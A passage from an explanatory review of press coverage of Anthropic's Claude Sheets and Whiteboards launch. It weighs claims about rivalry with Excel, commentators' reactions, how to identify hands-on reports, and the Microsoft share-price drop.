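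Engadget published *Anthropic takes on Google and Microsoft with Claude Sheets* (Bonifacic, 2026), also labelled as news, an hour after TechRadar's article. Bloomberg's report, which the Indian newspaper Deccan Chronicle carried as *Anthropic Unveils Office Tools Ahead of IPO, Taking on Microsoft* (2026), came even earlier, before the event where the tools were "set to be unveiled". Articles written this quickly can describe what a product is for, but they can't show whether a team still trusts its budget after a month of changes.

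Writers who relied on Anthropic's announcement interpreted one phrase differently. Anthropic wrote that Claude edits in the cells, "outlining each new edit so you can track changes". *Outlining* can mean drawing a line around a cell or briefly describing a change. Vonk and Quintet both took it to mean that Claude highlights its edits, while Slashdot, summarising TechCrunch's report, described Claude as "explaining its edits".

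The difference matters to anyone checking a sheet, because an outline shows that something in the cell is new but doesn't give the reason, as an explanation could. Highlighting is the more likely meaning because it fits better with tracking changes. Anyone with a paid plan could find out by asking Claude for a single edit.

### Is Claude Sheets a rival to Excel?

Most outlets presented the launch as a challenge to Microsoft and Google. Bonifacic did so in the headline, and Simons called Sheets "effectively" a rival to Excel and Google Sheets. In a report published in Deccan Chronicle, Bloomberg said Sheets "closely resembles" both and noted that Microsoft and Google also invest in Anthropic.

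According to Slashdot, TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had released its own workplace tools a few weeks earlier, for tasks such as visualising company information and making presentations. Anthropic and OpenAI both want to turn their products into what TechCrunch called "office suites of sorts". Meta is competing too, with an AI agent called Muse that can build small apps for particular tasks.

Anthropic describes Sheets much more modestly, calling its functionality simple and directing people who need all of Excel to Excel. Nicholas Lin, who leads Anthropic's products for office work, went further in a Bloomberg interview, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng) summarised in *Anthropic将发布办公套件整合AI功能 对抗微软、谷歌* (2026). Lin said Sheets is fairly basic for now and isn't meant for complex work such as financial modelling, where Anthropic's add-ins for existing spreadsheet programs work better.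 He also said Microsoft's and Google's products still have their place, especially for advanced use in large companies.

Lin had reasons to be modest, since Microsoft and Google are investors in his company and its add-ins run inside their programs. But the missing features support what he said, because an accountant who relies on pivot tables and protected ranges can't do the same work in Claude Sheets.

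A better case for the rivalry is that people could do their everyday spreadsheet work in Claude. The Chinese news agency Cailian Press, in 凤凰网's *微软股价跳水，Anthropic上市前夕推出AI办公套件* (2026), wrote that it is too early to call Sheets a replacement for Excel, but that Claude is changing from an assistant that helps produce the contents of a spreadsheet into a place where people keep and edit it. A manager who needs a budget for three hires could now build, share and update it without opening Excel. If many people do this with small tables, Microsoft and Google could lose everyday use long before Sheets can handle a financial model.

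The November tools are still not a full office suite. Microsoft's and Google's suites include email and calendars, and Anthropic added neither that day. Claude accesses email and calendars through connectors, often to Microsoft's and Google's own programs.

International Business Times' *Microsoft Stock Fell After Anthropic Launches Claude Sheets to Rival Excel* (2026) also mentions competition with Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Claude and Copilot were already competing before Sheets launched. A company that already pays for Excel may have to choose whether its staff use Copilot or Claude in it, and Anthropic can win that customer even if the company keeps Excel.

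### Opinions from commentators

Much like Lin, Vaughan-Nichols (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Wants to be Your Office, and Microsoft Investors Are Worried* that the new tools "won't replace Excel".

Vonk hadn't been able to try the tools when he wrote about them. He planned to use them for his own projects but didn't know whether his employer would allow them at work. The interactive connectors interested him more than anything else in the launch, including the spreadsheet and the whiteboard.

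He also raised a problem with the narrated videos that Claude Data can make, arguing that a confident voice explaining a wrong number is more persuasive than a spreadsheet showing the same number. The faulty hiring budget, for example, still shows $330,000 after overhead has risen to 25%. A colleague with the sheet open can select the total and inspect its formula, but one watching a video hears only that the team will cost $330,000 and has no cells to inspect. Vonk offers no test of whether the narration is more persuasive.

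Forlini wrote that the tools could encourage more businesses to subscribe if they automate a good share of office work, but that they could also "create mayhem" or use up tokens on material nobody uses. *Tokens* are the small pieces of text that a model processes, and AI companies use them to measure how much work it does. A team might, for instance, have Claude turn every retro into a slide deck because it takes only a one-sentence request, even if nobody opens the decks.

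Neither Anthropic nor Forlini has published figures on how common this is. A useful figure would be the share of artifacts that someone reopened a week later.

The most hostile reaction came from Slashdot user crunchy_one, who was glad to be retired and would "prefer to undergo a root canal" to using AI-enhanced office tools. The comment is about the idea of such tools and doesn't describe using Sheets or Whiteboards.

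### How to recognise a hands-on report

A search for reviews of Claude Sheets can easily turn up reviews of other products. For example, the complaints from Nicolas and Douglas Lother about extra charges are about the older Claude for Sheets.

A few details usually reveal which product a person used:

| Detail in the report | Product it probably describes |
|---|---|
| The person types =CLAUDE() or needs an API key | Claude for Sheets |
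| Claude is in a sidebar in Excel | Claude for Excel |
| Claude shows changes on cards in a Google file and waits for approval | Claude for Google Workspace |
| The person downloads an Excel file that Claude has just made, without editing it in Claude first | Claude's older file-creation feature |
| The person and Claude edit a sheet beside the chat, and the file isn't in Google | Claude Sheets |

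Whiteboards causes less confusion. But Claude can also build boards in Miro through a connector, so a complaint that Claude put notes in the wrong place might be about a Miro board.

Once the product is clear, the most useful reports give the exact request, so others can try it, along with the result and any corrections the person had to make. For example, "It built my budget in a minute, but two of the twelve formulas left out overhead" describes both speed and accuracy. The date also matters, because Anthropic is still adding features and a complaint from the first week may no longer apply.

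One correct spreadsheet is weak evidence that the tool is reliable. If Claude typed the overhead rate directly into the formulas in one of every five hiring budgets, four out of five people would get a correct sheet and might recommend the tool. The fifth might not notice the problem until the rate changed. A reviewer who made the same budget ten times in separate chats, then changed the overhead rate in each, would have about a 90% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

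### The legal team's review tool

Vonk describes one example Anthropic gave of results from its own staff. Anthropic's legal team used Claude to build a tool that reviews marketing material and suggests changes based on the team's written rules for what the company can say. Anthropic says this cut marketing reviews from three days to 24 hours, and stresses that the people who built the tool don't write code.

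The tool works in Slack, the workplace chat program, so its results don't show how well Claude Sheets or Claude Whiteboards works. At most, the example suggests that people who know their field can use Claude to build useful tools for it.

Even the review tool's figures are hard to interpret. Vonk notes that Anthropic gave no method or sample size, and he treats the claim as a sign of what is possible, not as proof that other teams will get the same result. The reported fall from three days to one could be an average, a typical case or the best case.

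The figures also probably measure how long the marketing team waits rather than how long a lawyer works. Suppose a review takes a lawyer one hour, but each request first waits more than two days in a queue. A tool that drafts the redlines immediately could greatly shorten marketing's wait, but the legal team would save no time if a lawyer still spent an hour checking them.

The figures also don't measure whether the reviews are as good as before. Reviews can be faster because the tool prepares the routine changes, or because it misses a risky claim that a lawyer would have stopped to discuss. To find out which, Anthropic would have to compare the mistakes that got through before and after the change.

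### Microsoft's share price

Microsoft's shares fell on the day of the launch, and several outlets linked the drop to the launch in their headlines. Their figures for the drop differ partly because they checked the price at different times. The market note for November 11 is *微软股价在上一交易日收跌2.2%后再跌2.2%* (2026), from the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily).

| Time | Microsoft's shares | Source |
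|---|---|---|
| November 10, low point during trading | Down more than 3% | Cailian Press on 凤凰网 |
| November 10, after the announcement | Down more than 2% | Forlini |
| November 10, close | Down 2.2% | 凤凰网 |
| November 11, about an hour into trading | Down a further 2.2% | 每日经济新闻 |

The shares were down more than 3% only briefly on November 10. When 每日经济新闻 published its note, they were down just over 4% over the two days.

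The launch could plausibly have contributed, given its timing, but none of these reports shows that it did. Cailian Press writes as though the news caused the drop, while 每日经济新闻 says only that the second fall came after the launch. Neither compares Microsoft with similar companies or rules out other news as the cause.

Anthropic also published the price range for its stock-market listing that day, and Lior Prosor, an investor at the venture fund Deep33, told Forlini it was lower than the market had expected. Because Microsoft owns part of Anthropic, a lower price would reduce the value of its stake. But Google is an investor too, and shares in its parent company, Alphabet, fell by only 0.27%, so the price range is unlikely to be the main explanation.

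A general fall in AI shares doesn't explain it well either. Parekh (2026), in *‘Cleared for Takeoff’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Nvidia. ARD #204*, wrote on November 11 that AI stocks were rallying, even though Nvidia had fallen for two days. A cause specific to Microsoft is therefore the better guess, and the launch is an obvious candidate.

Alphabet's small loss only partly fits that guess. Google Sheets competes with Claude Sheets as directly as Excel does, so if investors simply feared the new spreadsheet, both companies should have been hurt. Investors may have worried less about Alphabet because it earns most of its money from advertising, while office software is a large part of Microsoft's business.

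Investors may also have been thinking about much more than Sheets. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's moves had already worried investors several times in 2026, because they feared that AI could make traditional business software unnecessary. At the end of October, before Sheets came out, Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year, $10 billion more than a month earlier.

The investor Bill Ackman, founder of Pershing Square, remained optimistic about Microsoft after Anthropic's new product drove down its share price, according to *Anthropic新品引发微软股价下跌 但阿克曼仍看好其前景* (2026), published on the Chinese financial site East Money (东方财富网) three days after the launch.

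### Microsoft, Google and Miro

The following week, The Information's *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office* reported that the launch had "rattled" Microsoft's investors, but that the company's internal data looked less threatening so far. The data cover people who use Claude inside Microsoft's office programs for tasks such as sorting email.

This evidence is about add-ins such as Claude for Excel. Microsoft can see what happens in its own programs, but it presumably can't count people who build a budget in the Claude app. Claude Sheets was also only about a week old, so no data could show whether people would keep using it.

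If Excel users mostly stay with Copilot, Anthropic has a good reason to build Sheets, where Copilot isn't one click away. But those users might also have little interest in moving a spreadsheet to Claude. It would be more informative to know how many people cancel or reduce their Microsoft subscriptions after adopting Claude, but that would take many months to find out.

Simons and 凤凰网 quote only Anthropic on the launch, and neither includes a response from Microsoft, Google or Miro. All three both compete and cooperate with Anthropic. 凤凰网 says the same of Adobe, Atlassian and HubSpot, whose customers can now open a version of their programs inside Claude.

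Miro has more at stake than Microsoft or Google because whiteboards are its main business. It benefits if people start a board in Claude and continue it in Miro, as Anthropic suggests they can, but it loses customers if teams that would once have opened a Miro account find Claude's board good enough.
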